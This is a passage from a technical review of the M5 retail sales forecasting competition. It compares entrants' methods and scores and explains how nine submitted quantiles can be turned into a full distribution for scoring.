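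The winning team did not use prices, according to Lokad, and neither did the sixth-placed team. Lokad says this was because prices were available only for the past, but the organisers' price file also covered the evaluation window. The winning forecasts took a couple of hours to make on a workstation.

None of the top entrants reported modifying the boosting software. Januschowski and colleagues think trees did so well partly because the software could be used as it was. LightGBM runs quickly, works well with its default settings and accepts features on any scale, so teams could spend their time on features and validation. Several teams used its Tweedie loss, which suits data with many zeros, for their point forecasts. Neural networks could compete, but they took more skill to set up.

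### A blend of trees and neural networks

Nasios and Vogklis, who finished third, derived all nine quantiles from a single point forecast. They first predicted the sales of each item in each store on each day from about 80 features, including past sales, prices, holidays and SNAP days. They used each day's prediction as an input for the next day's.

They blended four groups of models:

- one LightGBM model trained on all stores
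- ten LightGBM models, one for each store
- a set of neural networks built with the Keras library
- a neural network built with the fastai library

The team combined its models in a weighted geometric average, giving the store-specific trees a weight of 3.5 out of 6. For the last of the 28 days, it dropped the Keras networks because their forecasts showed an unexplained peak. Blending the models moved the entry up by almost 90 places.

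The team used the blended forecast as the median and multiplied it by fixed factors to get the other eight quantiles. They chose these factors to minimise the WSPL on the last 28 days of known sales. The factors for four of the aggregation levels show how uncertainty grows as the series become smaller:

| Probability level | Aggregation level 1 (all sales) | Aggregation level 3 (one store) | Aggregation level 10 (one item, all stores) | Aggregation level 12 (one item, one store) |
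|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.890 | 0.848 | 0.249 | 0.005 |
| 0.025 | 0.922 | 0.893 | 0.416 | 0.055 |
| 0.165 | 0.963 | 0.950 | 0.707 | 0.295 |
| 0.25 | 0.973 | 0.964 | 0.795 | 0.446 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.027 | 1.036 | 1.218 | 1.884 |
| 0.835 | 1.037 | 1.049 | 1.323 | 2.328 |
| 0.975 | 1.078 | 1.107 | 1.720 | 3.548 |
| 0.995 | 1.143 | 1.186 | 2.041 | 4.066 |

If a store's median forecast were 4,100 units, as in Forecast B, its 95% interval would run from 3,661 to 4,539. Every store's interval has the same relative width every day, whether its sales are steady or erratic.

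The method is weakest for slow sellers. The point forecasts came from models trained to predict the mean, which can differ widely from the median for these items. An item that sells 0.4 units a day on average usually has a median of zero. The team therefore corrected the outer eight quantiles at aggregation level 12 with quantiles of each item's own past sales. In the final formula, past daily sales had a weight of 70%, with more weight on the last 28 days than on the last year. Past weekly sales had 10%, and the factor method had only 20%. Although this was a machine-learning entry, its predicted spread for an item's sales in a store therefore came mostly from the item's sales history. At aggregation level 11, the correction had a weight of just 9%. Nasios and Vogklis credit these corrections with lifting them to a prize-winning place.

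The team set the factors on a validation window covering days 1,914 to 1,941, but the printed training period for that window runs to day 1,940. If this is not a misprint, the team measured the spread on days the models had already seen, which would tend to make the intervals too narrow.

### Ten thousand simulated sales paths

de Rezende and colleagues took the distribution route. They assumed that each day's sales of an item in a store follow a negative binomial distribution, with mean *λ* and variance *λ*(1 + *θ*). The parameter *θ* lets sales vary more than under a Poisson distribution. The mean is the product of two numbers:

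*λ*(*t*) = *z*(*t*) × *l*(*t*).

Here *z* is the item's underlying sales rate, and *l* is a calendar multiplier. After each day's sales *y*, the model updates the rate by exponential smoothing:

*z*(*t* + 1) = *α* × *y*(*t*)/*l*(*t*) + (1 − *α*) × *z*(*t*).

Suppose an item has an underlying rate of 1.2 units and a Saturday multiplier of 1.3, so its expected Saturday sales are 1.56 units. With *θ* = 0.8, the variance is 2.81 and the chance of selling nothing is 32%, compared with 21% under a Poisson distribution with the same mean. If three units sell, the model divides by 1.3 to remove the Saturday effect and gets 2.31. With *α* = 0.05, the underlying rate rises from 1.2 to about 1.26.

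The team calculated the multipliers by hand from department sales in each store, because a single item sells too little to show a clear weekly or yearly pattern. The multipliers covered the month, the day of the week and the day of the month, with adjustments for SNAP payments and for events such as Easter. The team then used a grid search to choose *α*, *θ* and the underlying rate at the end of the training data. In its paper, the team says it chose the values that made past sales most probable, while Vermorel says the search minimised the pinball loss.

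The team simulated 10,000 paths, drawing each day's sales from this distribution and updating the rate before drawing the next day's. The 0.975 quantile for a given day is roughly the 9,750th-lowest of that day's simulated sales. Only about 50 simulated values lie above the 0.995 quantile, but the team found that running more simulations brought little improvement.

The entry did less well on the larger totals. De Rezende and colleagues suggest that the negative binomial suits these totals poorly because their variance is small relative to their mean. But the factors that Nasios and Vogklis fitted imply a relatively large variance. The interval of 3,661 to 4,539 for a store corresponds to a standard deviation of about 224 units, and so a variance about 12 times the mean. Vermorel's explanation, which Lokad had not tested, is that totals contain enough information to support a more flexible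 distribution, which two parameters may be too few to describe.

### The official results

Lokad reports 909 teams in the contest and de Rezende and colleagues report 909 participants, while Buchweitz and colleagues write "almost 900". The larger number is probably Kaggle's count when the contest closed, and the smaller one a count made after the organisers had excluded some teams. The difference does not affect the scores.

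| Entry or benchmark | WSPL | Difference from the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday Low SPLices (1st) | 0.154 | |
| GoodsForecast (2nd) | 0.159 | 3% higher |
| de Rezende and colleagues (6th) | 0.162 | 5% higher |
| ARIMA, best of the organisers' benchmarks | about 0.205 | 33% higher |
| ETS | about 0.206 | 34% higher |

The scores for the three entries come from de Rezende and colleagues. The benchmark scores follow from the percentage improvements they report, so they are approximate. ARIMA and ETS are too close to separate with confidence. The improvements also show where the sixth-placed entry gained on them:

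| Aggregation level | Entry's score | ARIMA's score (approximate) | Improvement over ARIMA | Improvement over ETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.16 | 49% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.097 | 0.15 | 34% | 39% |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.16 | 27% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.102 | 0.15 | 31% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.121 | 0.17 | 28% | 31% |
| 6 | 0.120 | 0.17 | 29% | 33% |
| 7 | 0.142 | 0.20 | 30% | 29% |
| 8 | 0.141 | 0.18 | 21% | 23% |
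| 9 | 0.175 | 0.20 | 13% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.304 | 0.32 | 6% | 2% |
| 11 | 0.274 | 0.30 | 8% | 7% |
| 12 | 0.264 | 0.30 | 13% | 12% |

About 84% of this entry's overall lead over ARIMA comes from aggregation levels 1 to 9, even though the team put most of its work into levels 10 to 12. The improvement at level 10 may be small because the simulations treat stores as independent. If an item tends to sell well in several stores on the same day, its total sales vary more than the summed simulations do, so the intervals are too narrow.

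The winner's lead over this entry must also come from the coarser series, since the winner had the higher loss at aggregation level 12. The order changes again when the entries are ranked on each series without weights. Chiew and Choong (2022), in *A solution for M5 Forecasting*, report that their combination of LightGBM and DeepAR finished 13th on the WSPL but had the best average rank across the series. The entry by de Rezende and colleagues was third on that measure.

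### Losses by probability level and aggregation level

Chen, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating quantile forecasts in the M5 uncertainty competition*, break down performance by probability level and by aggregation level, and contrast the results with theoretical predictions. An elementary calculation, separate from theirs, shows what pattern to expect even from perfect forecasts. If sales follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the true quantile at probability level *p* has an expected pinball loss of

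*σ* × *φ*(*z*),

where *z* is the quantile of the standard normal distribution at *p*, and *φ* is the height of the bell curve at that point. The loss is largest at the median and falls off equally on both sides. The table compares this pattern with the scores of de Rezende and colleagues, with each loss divided by the loss at the median.

| Probability level | Perfect forecast, normal distribution | Sixth-placed entry | Entry's improvement over ARIMA |
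|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 5% |
| 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 22% |
| 0.165 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 28% |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 22% |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 17% |
| 0.835 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 14% |
| 0.975 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 13% |
| 0.995 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 23% |

The entry's losses are close to the theoretical pattern, so most of the variation across probability levels comes from the loss function rather than the forecaster's skill. Losses from 0.75 to 0.975 are higher than at the matching levels below the median, as expected for sales that can surge but cannot fall below zero.

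The leading entries differed most, proportionally, in the tails. Januschowski and colleagues list the losses of the top five at aggregation level 12, using their own weighting. At the median, the losses ranged from 0.690 to 0.766, and the runner-up did slightly better than the winner. At the 0.995 quantile, they ranged from 0.055 for the winner to 0.077 for the runner-up. At the 0.005 quantile, the winner's loss was 0.010 and the runner-up's was 0.042. If the loss is defined in the usual way, as twice the pinball loss divided by total sales, a forecast of zero for every item would also score 0.010 there. The winner did better at this quantile by avoiding positive forecasts on days without sales, when each unit of excess adds 0.995 to the pinball loss. The runner-up's lowest quantiles must sometimes have been above zero. The runner-up, GoodsForecast, had estimated its quantiles separately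 from its point forecasts, using what Chiew and Choong call a histogram algorithm.

The best method can differ from one quantile to another. *Product sales probabilistic forecasting*, a later comparison on the M5 data, concludes that forecasters should choose different methods for different quantiles.

The same theory helps to explain why scores differ between aggregation levels. If daily sales are independent draws from one unchanging normal distribution, the average absolute change from one day to the next is 1.13*σ*, and a perfect forecast has an average scaled loss of about 0.165. For an item that sells a single unit on fewer than one day in 200, all nine true quantiles are zero and a perfect forecast has a scaled loss of about 0.25. Slow sellers therefore have higher scaled losses even when the forecasts are perfect. Forecasts of total sales can score well below 0.165 because much of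 the daily change in total sales is a weekly pattern, which raises the scale but is easy to predict. The sixth-placed entry scored 0.081 at aggregation level 1 and 0.264 at level 12, but this doesn't mean that its item forecasts were three times worse.

### Kolassa's benchmarks for counts

The lead over ARIMA is less informative if ARIMA is a poor benchmark. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, objects that the organisers' benchmarks calculated quantiles from a normal distribution, as the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. For an item that sells one or two units a day, this gives fractional or even negative quantiles. The winners might have beaten such a benchmark only because they took into account that sales are whole numbers.

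Kolassa therefore reran the comparison with six simple benchmarks suited to counts. He fitted each to the entire history of every series separately, without modelling any change over time. Two took the quantiles of past sales, one from all days and the other only from the same weekday. The other four used Poisson or negative binomial distributions, with or without an extra probability of zero sales. Where a series varied no more than a Poisson distribution would, the negative binomial benchmark switched to the Conway–Maxwell–Poisson distribution, which can be narrower.

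| Benchmark or entry | Aggregation level 1 | Aggregation level 9 | Aggregation level 12 | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past quantiles | 0.501 | 0.464 | 0.312 | 0.443 |
| Past quantiles by weekday | 0.507 | 0.439 | 0.310 | 0.428 |
| Poisson | 1.074 | 0.813 | 0.360 | 0.813 |
| Poisson with extra zeros | 1.074 | 0.808 | 0.327 | 0.798 |
| Negative binomial with extra zeros | 3.034 | 0.577 | 0.312 | 1.236 |
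| Negative binomial or Conway–Maxwell–Poisson | 3.034 | 1.635 | 0.349 | 1.872 |
| ARIMA (approximate) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| de Rezende and colleagues | 0.081 | 0.175 | 0.264 | 0.162 |

At aggregation level 12, Kolassa judges the count benchmarks competitive with the 50 published entries. This is true of the entries as a group, but plain past quantiles still have an 18% higher loss than the best entry. The count benchmarks do badly on the coarser series. Past quantiles mix sales from 2011 with sales from 2016, and the Poisson distribution is far too narrow for large totals. Kolassa suspects that numerical problems in the fitting caused the very high losses of the two negative binomial versions.

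ARIMA appears slightly better than all six even at aggregation level 12, which surprised Kolassa. He suggests that following changes in sales over time may matter more than treating sales as counts. The pinball loss probably also contributes, because it barely penalises forecasts of negative sales. If an item's forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 1.2 units and a standard deviation of 1.5, its three lowest quantiles are −2.7, −1.7 and −0.3. Replacing them with zeros would lower the average loss by only 0.011 a day, about 4% of the average loss of 0.271 in the earlier example with Forecast A.

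The organisers' benchmarks already included one much like Kolassa's simplest, the Kernel method, which smooths past sales into a distribution. Judging by the improvements that de Rezende and colleagues report, it scored about 0.44 overall and 0.31 at aggregation level 12, almost the same as plain past quantiles. The rerun confirms that switching to counts does not by itself produce a stronger benchmark than ARIMA, and Kolassa concludes that the competition's results hold.

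### Whether machine learning won

Nasios and Vogklis say that one of the most important results of M5 was that machine learning outperformed statistical methods. They are right in terms of prizes, since boosted trees won both tracks and took most of the top places. Kolassa's benchmarks also scored far worse overall than the winner.

The claim is weaker as a comparison of methods, because the organisers ran ARIMA and ETS as standard reference points, while the leading teams had months to study the data. A better comparison is with the entry by de Rezende and colleagues, a carefully built statistical model that used no machine learning and closed about five-sixths of the gap between ARIMA and the winner. The advantage of boosted trees over a well-made statistical model was therefore at most the remaining sixth, and this model was weak on the coarser series that decided the contest.

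The number of boosted-tree entries near the top is also weaker evidence for the method than it seems. If most of the 900 or so teams used boosted trees, most of the top entries would use them even if the method had no advantage. Using machine learning did not guarantee a good result. Kolassa points out that only 7.5% of teams in the Accuracy track beat the best benchmark, which forecast item sales by simple exponential smoothing and added up the forecasts to get the totals. He acknowledges that some of the other teams may have lost interest after a first attempt.

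Vermorel goes further and argues that the more sophisticated models captured nothing beyond the calendar effects, current rate of sales, spread and drift in his colleagues' sixth-placed model, because otherwise they would have beaten it on single items. This is reasonable for item sales in one store, where chance accounts for much of the loss and even past quantiles do fairly well. It doesn't extend to the totals, where the winner captured something that his colleagues' model missed. The official weights favoured teams that could forecast these large, fairly regular series, on which boosted trees had a real but modest lead.

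## Estimating a cumulative distribution from nine quantiles

A manager may want to know the probability that the store in Forecast B will sell at most 4,200 units. The forecaster gave a median of 4,100 and a 0.75 quantile of 4,350 but no quantiles between them, so the manager has to estimate the CDF at 4,200.

Two common loss functions need more information about the forecast distribution than the nine quantiles give. The continuous ranked probability (CRP) loss compares the forecast CDF with a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. It squares the gap between them at every value and adds up the squares, so it needs the whole CDF. The logarithmic loss is minus the natural logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome, where the density is the slope of the CDF. The variance, which Buchweitz and colleagues use to separate cautious forecasters from confident ones, also depends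 on the whole distribution.

Wadsworth, Niemi and Reich (2023), in *Mixture Distributions for Probabilistic Forecasts of Disease Outbreaks*, conclude that neither the CRP loss nor the logarithmic loss can be applied directly to quantiles. They note that a weighted average of interval scores approximates the CRP loss. The logarithmic loss has no similar approximation because it depends on the slope of the CDF, and nine points on the CDF don't limit that slope at any one value.

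The missing information has to be assumed. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that infinitely many distributions match any finite set of quantiles. Under Forecast B, the chance of selling at most 4,200 units can be anything from 0.50 to just under 0.75. The density at 4,200 can be anything from zero upwards, since the CDF may be flat there or very steep. Buchweitz and colleagues therefore treat a submission as the class of distributions that share its quantiles. They pick one member to represent the class and use that member's loss as the forecast's loss.

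They developed their method for the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, a public collection of American pandemic forecasts with 23 probability levels spaced at most 0.05 apart. The M5 file has only nine levels, with gaps of 0.25 on either side of the median, so the choice of representative matters more. *Static and Dynamic Models for Multivariate Distribution Forecasts* (2020) recommends concentrating the probability levels in the tails, which are harder to fit than the centre. The M5 organisers did this to some extent.

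### Ways to fill the gaps

The table applies four conversion methods to Forecast B.

| Method | Chance of at most 4,200 units | Implied density | Keeps the nine quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step function | 0.50 | None | Yes |
| Straight lines between quantiles | 0.60 | Flat blocks | Yes |
| Monotone spline | 0.60 | Curved pieces | Yes |
| Normal distribution, least-squares fit | 0.57 | Bell curve | No |

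A step function keeps the CDF at one quantile's probability level until the next quantile. *Static and Dynamic Models for Multivariate Distribution Forecasts* attributes this approach to Koenker and Bassett (1982). Because the step function puts all the probability on isolated values, an analyst can calculate a CRP loss from it but not a useful logarithmic loss. If actual sales were 4,200 units and that was not one of those values, the density would be zero and the logarithmic loss infinite.

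Straight lines spread the probability evenly between neighbouring quantiles. The value 4,200 lies 100 units into a gap of 250, so the CDF there is

0.5 + 0.25 × 100/250 = 0.60.

The density is constant between adjacent quantiles and jumps at each quantile. At 4,900 units, for example, it falls from 0.00031 to 0.00007 per unit. The logarithmic loss is therefore 8.1 if sales are just below 4,900 and 9.6 if they are just above, although the forecaster probably saw little difference between the two outcomes.

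A monotone spline joins the points with smooth curves that never slope downwards. *distfromq*, a package for the statistical language R, fits one and then, by default, replaces it with short straight lines on a fine grid, so the resulting density is a histogram with narrow bars. A smooth CDF can still have an uneven slope. With one standard choice of slopes at the quantiles, the spline's density for Forecast B falls to about 0.00003 near 5,100 units and rises again to about 0.00007 at 5,200, although the forecast gives no reason to think 5,200 units is more likely than 5,100.

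Fitting a parametric family, such as the normal distribution, gives a unique answer but ignores some of the submission. Perez-Diaz and colleagues show that two quantiles determine a normal distribution. Forecast B's 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles give a mean of 4,100 and a standard deviation of 371, but the 0.995 quantile of this distribution is 5,055, whereas the submitted value is 5,200. A least-squares fit to all nine quantiles gives a mean of 4,133 and a standard deviation of 383, but matches none of the nine exactly. Its 0.995 quantile is 5,121.

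Another method, kernel smoothing, treats the quantiles as a random sample and estimates a density from them. It is a bad choice for the M5 file because it would give each of the nine values one ninth of the probability, so the four outermost would together receive 44%. The standard deviation of Forecast B would be at least 624 units, compared with about 380 to 400 under the better methods.

Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Quantile Forecast Matching with a Bayesian Quantile Gaussian Process Model*, tested several methods on simulated data. They drew samples of 50 to 5,000 values from a normal distribution, estimated 23 quantiles from each sample, and measured how closely each method recovered the original distribution. The spline's CDFs were about as accurate as those of fitted normal distributions, but its densities were much less accurate, especially with small samples. One of their density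 measures, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected extra logarithmic loss from using the wrong distribution, so the choice of conversion is likely to matter more for the logarithmic loss than for the CRP loss. The test favored the normal fits because the data were normal, but the spline's density also wiggled when the data came from other distributions.

Wadsworth and Niemi's method allows for random error in the quantiles, which arises when entrants simulate their forecasts. If Forecast B came from 10,000 simulated values, its 0.995 quantile would have a standard error of about 26 units. But Wadsworth and Niemi report fitting times of up to about seven seconds per distribution, and one M5 entry contains 42,840 × 28 = 1,199,520 distributions. At seven seconds each, a single processor would need about 97 days per entry.

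### A piecewise linear density with exponential tails

Buchweitz and colleagues specify the density rather than the CDF. Between the lowest and highest submitted quantiles, the density consists of straight segments that meet at the quantiles (the knots). Outside that range, it follows exponential curves, each matched to the two outermost quantiles on its side. They calculate the losses and the forecast variance from this distribution. They describe the procedure for the Covid-19 forecasts and state that they followed the same strategy for M5. The procedure requires nine strictly increasing quantiles, so ties and crossings need separate treatment.

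In an exponential tail, the chance of exceeding a value shrinks by the same factor with every additional unit. For the upper tail of Forecast B, with *r* as the rate of decline, the chance of selling more than *y* units is

P(*Y* > *y*) = 0.025 × e^(−*r* × (*y* − 4,900)).

This equals 0.025 at 4,900, as the 0.975 quantile requires. It must also equal 0.005 at 5,200, so

e^(−300*r*) = 0.005/0.025 = 1/5, and *r* = ln 5/300 ≈ 0.00536.

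The chance of sales above a given level falls by a factor of five again over the next 300 units, which leaves 0.1% of the probability above 5,500 units. On days when sales exceed 5,200, the average excess is 1/*r*, or 186 units. The lower tail follows the same rule. Its two outer quantiles are 200 units apart, so the chance of sales below a given level falls by a factor of five every 200 units, and 0.1% of the probability lies below 3,000.

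The outer probability levels are the same for every M5 forecast, so the average overshoot is always 62% of the gap between the top two quantiles. A forecaster who sets the top two quantiles a little too close together therefore gets a thin tail everywhere above the 0.995 quantile, even if they did not mean to forecast anything about sales in that range.

### Whether the description fixes one density

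The straight segments have nine heights, one at each knot. The probability in each of the eight intervals gives one equation:

height at the left knot + height at the right knot = 2 × probability in the interval / width of the interval.

Eight equations can't determine nine heights, so one remains free. Once the analyst picks any one height, the equations give the other eight.

An obvious way to settle it is to make the density continuous where the top segment meets the upper tail. The tail's density at 5,200 units is 0.005 × 0.00536 = 0.0000268, or 0.27% of the probability per 100 units. The interval from 4,900 to 5,200 contains 2% of the probability over 300 units, so the densities at its two ends must add up to 1.33% per 100 units, and the density at 4,900 is 1.07%. Repeating this for each lower interval gives the middle column of this table.

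| Sales at the knot | Height if continuous with the upper tail (% per 100 units) | Height at the middle of the valid range (% per 100 units) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | −0.84 | 0.11 |
| 3,400 | 2.84 | 1.89 |
| 3,750 | 5.16 | 6.11 |
| 3,850 | 11.84 | 10.89 |
| 4,100 | 8.16 | 9.11 |
| 4,350 | 11.84 | 10.89 |
| 4,450 | 5.16 | 6.11 |
| 4,900 | 1.07 | 0.11 |
| 5,200 | 0.27 | 1.22 |

The density zigzags, with a dip at the median, and is negative from the lowest knot, at 3,200 units, to about 3,246. The logarithmic loss would be undefined for sales in that range, because a negative number has no real logarithm. Starting from the lower tail instead doesn't help, since the density then turns negative at 4,900.

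The zigzag arises because each equation fixes the sum of two neighbouring heights, so raising one height lowers the next, raises the one after that, and so on to the other end. For a symmetric forecast, these shifts balance. With the quantiles of a standard normal distribution, the density joins both tails smoothly, is never negative, and is within 12% of the true density at every knot. Its variance is 1.01, close to the correct value of 1. Straight lines in the CDF with the same tails give 1.11, because they put too much probability in the outer half of each gap. The method therefore works well on symmetric, bell-shaped forecasts, but forecast B is slightly skewed, as sales forecasts often are, and that is enough to make the method fail.

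Forecast B has a valid density if the analyst allows a jump at each end. The height at 5,200 must then be between 1.11% and 1.33% per 100 units, at least four times the height of the tail that begins there. The last column of the table uses the middle of this range. The density falls almost to zero at 4,900 and then rises towards 5,200. A sale of 4,900 units would therefore have a logarithmic loss of 11.4, while a sale of 5,200, which is further from the median, would have a loss of only 9.0.

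For some forecasts, no valid height exists. If Forecast B's 0.975 quantile were 4,950 instead of 4,900, every density that solves the eight equations would be negative somewhere. The analyst would have to let the density jump at the knots inside the range as well, so that each interval could have its own slope. A flat density in each interval would always work, and would make the CDF a straight line between knots.

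Buchweitz and colleagues do not explain in their written description how they chose the free height or what they did when no valid one existed. This omission is not evidence of an error in their results. For anyone repeating the comparison, their public code is a better source for this step than the appendix.

### How tail assumptions change the variance and the loss

Any method that stops at the outermost quantiles leaves 1% of the probability unassigned. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (2021), a study of electricity demand, gives two ways to assign it, using either fixed bounds on the outcome or a parametric tail. Sales have a lower bound of zero but no known upper bound. Even the lower bound can be a poor guide, because spreading the lowest 0.5% of Forecast B evenly between 0 and 3,200 units would imply average sales of about 1,600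 units on the store's worst days.

| Between the outermost quantiles | Beyond them | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines in the CDF | All probability placed on the outermost quantiles | 155,600 | 394 |
| Straight lines in the CDF | Normal tails | 158,500 | 398 |
| Straight lines in the CDF | Exponential tails | 159,200 | 399 |
| Straight lines in the CDF | Exponential above, even spread down to zero below | 189,500 | 435 |
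| Straight lines in the CDF | Cauchy tails | Not finite | Not finite |
| Piecewise linear density, middle of the valid range | Exponential tails | 143,800 | 379 |

The choice between normal and exponential tails hardly affects the variance of this forecast, but the lower bound of zero raises it by 19%. Cauchy tails shrink so slowly that the variance is not finite. Between the outermost quantiles, replacing straight lines with the piecewise linear density lowers the variance by about 10%. An analyst comparing the variances of different entrants should convert all their quantiles to distributions in the same way.

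The logarithmic loss is more sensitive after an extreme sale. Each tail in the next table matches the same two quantiles, 4,900 and 5,200. The tail in the last row extends the final straight line of the CDF, following the rule in *Density forecast transformations* (2024).

| Upper tail | Chance of more than 5,500 units | Loss if 5,500 units sell | Loss if 6,000 sell | Loss if 7,000 sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
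| Exponential | 0.10% | 12.1 | 14.8 | 20.2 |
| Normal | 0.07% | 12.2 | 16.0 | 26.8 |
| Cauchy | 0.28% | 12.4 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| Last straight line extended | 0 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

When 5,500 units sell, the first three tails give nearly the same loss. When 7,000 sell, the losses differ by up to 12, more than the entire loss on an ordinary day (about 6.9 when 4,200 units sell). The extended straight line reaches a CDF of 1 at 5,275 units, so it gives zero probability to higher sales. That rule was written for forecasts with 99 quantiles and is unsafe with nine.

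The CRP loss barely changes with the shape of the tail. If 7,000 units sell, the loss is about 2,665 with an exponential or normal tail and 2,660 with a Cauchy tail. The tail holds only 0.5% of the probability, so its shape can move the CDF by at most 0.005 at any value. The logarithmic loss, by contrast, depends on ratios between densities, which can be very large even when both densities are tiny.

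Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. They took 23 quantiles from a lognormal distribution, which is skewed to the right, and used them to rebuild the distribution with normal tails and with Cauchy tails. All three versions had identical weighted interval scores, because that score uses only the quantiles. Their CDFs looked almost the same, but their logarithmic losses diverged substantially in the tails. Ray and colleagues conclude that a logarithmic loss cannot be calculated from quantiles alone. Tibshirani is an author of both this paper and the one that compares M5 entrants by logarithmic loss. The two papers are compatible if the M5 losses are read as losses of the distributions chosen to represent the quantiles.

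Errors can also arise in the tail step. *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (2026) prints a simulation recipe from Mitchell and colleagues (2024). The recipe sorts the quantiles, draws evenly between neighbours, and uses normal tails matched to the two outer quantiles on each side. With 10,000 draws, Forecast B would get 2,500 between the median and the 0.75 quantile and 50 in the upper tail. But as printed, the recipe takes those 50 draws from the entire fitted normal distribution. That distribution has a mean of 3,945 units, so almost all 50 would fall below 5,200, leaving the tail nearly empty. The analyst has to restrict the tail draws to values beyond the outermost quantile.

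### Submitting a distribution instead of quantiles

Organisers of future competitions could avoid the conversion by asking for distributions instead of quantiles. Wadsworth and colleagues propose mixture distributions, which are weighted averages of standard distributions such as the normal and the lognormal. A forecaster submits the family, parameters and weight of each component. Anyone can then calculate the density, the CDF and both losses directly, and the choice of tails is left to the forecaster.

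Submitting mixture distributions instead of quantiles need not make the files larger. In the Covid-19 Forecast Hub's format, 23 quantiles take up 138 cells, and Wadsworth and colleagues calculate that a mixture of 17 components would take up 136. For M5, two components with four entries each would fit in the space of the nine quantiles for each day. These could represent a probability of zero sales and a negative binomial distribution for the rest, although Wadsworth and colleagues concentrate on continuous outcomes.

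This format suits forecasters who already model a distribution, as the sixth-placed M5 team did. Entrants who trained a separate model for each quantile would have to convert their quantiles into a distribution themselves. They could judge better than a later analyst what their forecasts imply about extreme sales, but many might accept their software's default.

### Checking a conversion

The simplest test of a conversion is to calculate the nine quantiles of the converted distribution and compare them with the submitted ones. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) describes a conversion that reproduces its input quantiles exactly. It first separates any isolated values that carry probability, and it matches normal tails to the outer quantiles. If all nine quantiles are reproduced exactly, every pinball loss stays the same, and so does the WSPL.

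The least-squares normal distribution fails this test. If 4,500 units sell, its nine quantiles have an average pinball loss of 65.7, which is 14% below Forecast B's 76.4. An analyst who used this fit would credit the forecaster with a better forecast for that day than the one submitted.

A density can match all nine quantiles and still be negative in places, as the zigzag density for Forecast B is. With straight segments, the density is lowest at one end of each interval, so checking the nine knots is sufficient. An analyst should run this check on every forecast and report how many fail, because a program may otherwise drop the failures silently or replace negative densities with a small positive number. Either would change the comparison, probably most for entrants with more skewed forecasts.

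Conversions can also be tested on known distributions, because a method that distorts the loss of a known distribution will also distort the loss of an entrant's forecast. An example in the documentation for *distfromq* takes quantiles from a lognormal distribution, rebuilds the distribution with three types of tail, and plots the results against the original. For M5, sensible test cases would include a skewed distribution with the spread of store totals and a negative binomial with the low counts of single items.

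The last check is to repeat the whole comparison with a second conversion. *distfromq* is convenient for forecasts without ties because it differs from the method of Buchweitz and colleagues both between the quantiles and in the tails. It also lets the user switch between normal, lognormal and Cauchy tails while keeping everything else the same, which shows whether a difference comes from the tails. For Forecast B, a sale of 4,200 units has a logarithmic loss of about 6.9 under straight lines, the spline, the fitted normal distribution and the piecewise linear density, but at 4,900 units the spline gives 8.6 and the piecewise linear density 11.4. If two entrants swap ranks when the analyst changes the conversion, their nine quantiles don't contain enough information to rank them by that loss.

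## Zero sales, tied quantiles and crossed quantiles

To build a density from a submission, Buchweitz and colleagues need nine different quantiles in increasing order. Forecast B has them, but the four lowest quantiles of Forecast A are all zero. Most forecasts for single items in single stores resemble Forecast A.

The four demand types from the first section show why. The table defines each type and gives its share from de Rezende and colleagues.

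| Demand type | Average gap between days with a sale | Squared coefficient of variation of the quantities sold | Share of item-store series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent | 1.32 days or more | Below 0.49 | 73% |
| Lumpy | 1.32 days or more | 0.49 or more | 17% |
| Smooth | Below 1.32 days | Below 0.49 | 7% |
| Erratic | Below 1.32 days | 0.49 or more | 3% |

Intermittent and lumpy items make up 90% of the series, and each sells nothing on at least 24% of days. The 90% figure depends on how the analyst prepares the data. Damato, Azzimonti and Corani (2025), in *Intermittent time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood*, count 29,003 series (95%) with an average gap between sales above 1.32 days, perhaps because they kept the zeros from before each item's launch.

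Methods made for continuous outcomes handle such series badly, but this is easy to miss in their point forecasts. Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026), in *fable.intermittent*, ran eleven methods on 280 of the M5 item series. The two methods that used normal distributions had mean forecasts almost as good as the best, with scaled errors of 0.844 and 0.854 against 0.830. At probability level 0.995, however, their scaled pinball losses were 0.200 and 0.207, against 0.071 for the best method. A normal distribution is symmetric, so it can't fit both many zeros and an occasional large sale. Ziel shows that even a Poisson distribution, which is made for counts, allows for too few zeros in these data.

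### What Forecast A leaves open

Forecast A puts the chance of selling nothing somewhere from 0.25 to just under 0.5. For whole-number sales, the logarithmic loss can use the probability of the outcome instead of a density. If nothing sells, Forecast A's loss is therefore somewhere between −ln 0.5 = 0.69 and −ln 0.25 = 1.39. The same reasoning gives ranges for other outcomes:

| Units | Chance of at most this many | Logarithmic loss for "at most this many", if true | Chance of exactly this many | Logarithmic loss if exactly this many sell |
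|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.69 to 1.39 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.69 to 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.29 to 0.69 | 0 to 0.5 | Above 0.69, no upper limit |
| 2 | 0.75 to 0.835 | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0 to 0.335 | Above 1.09, no upper limit |

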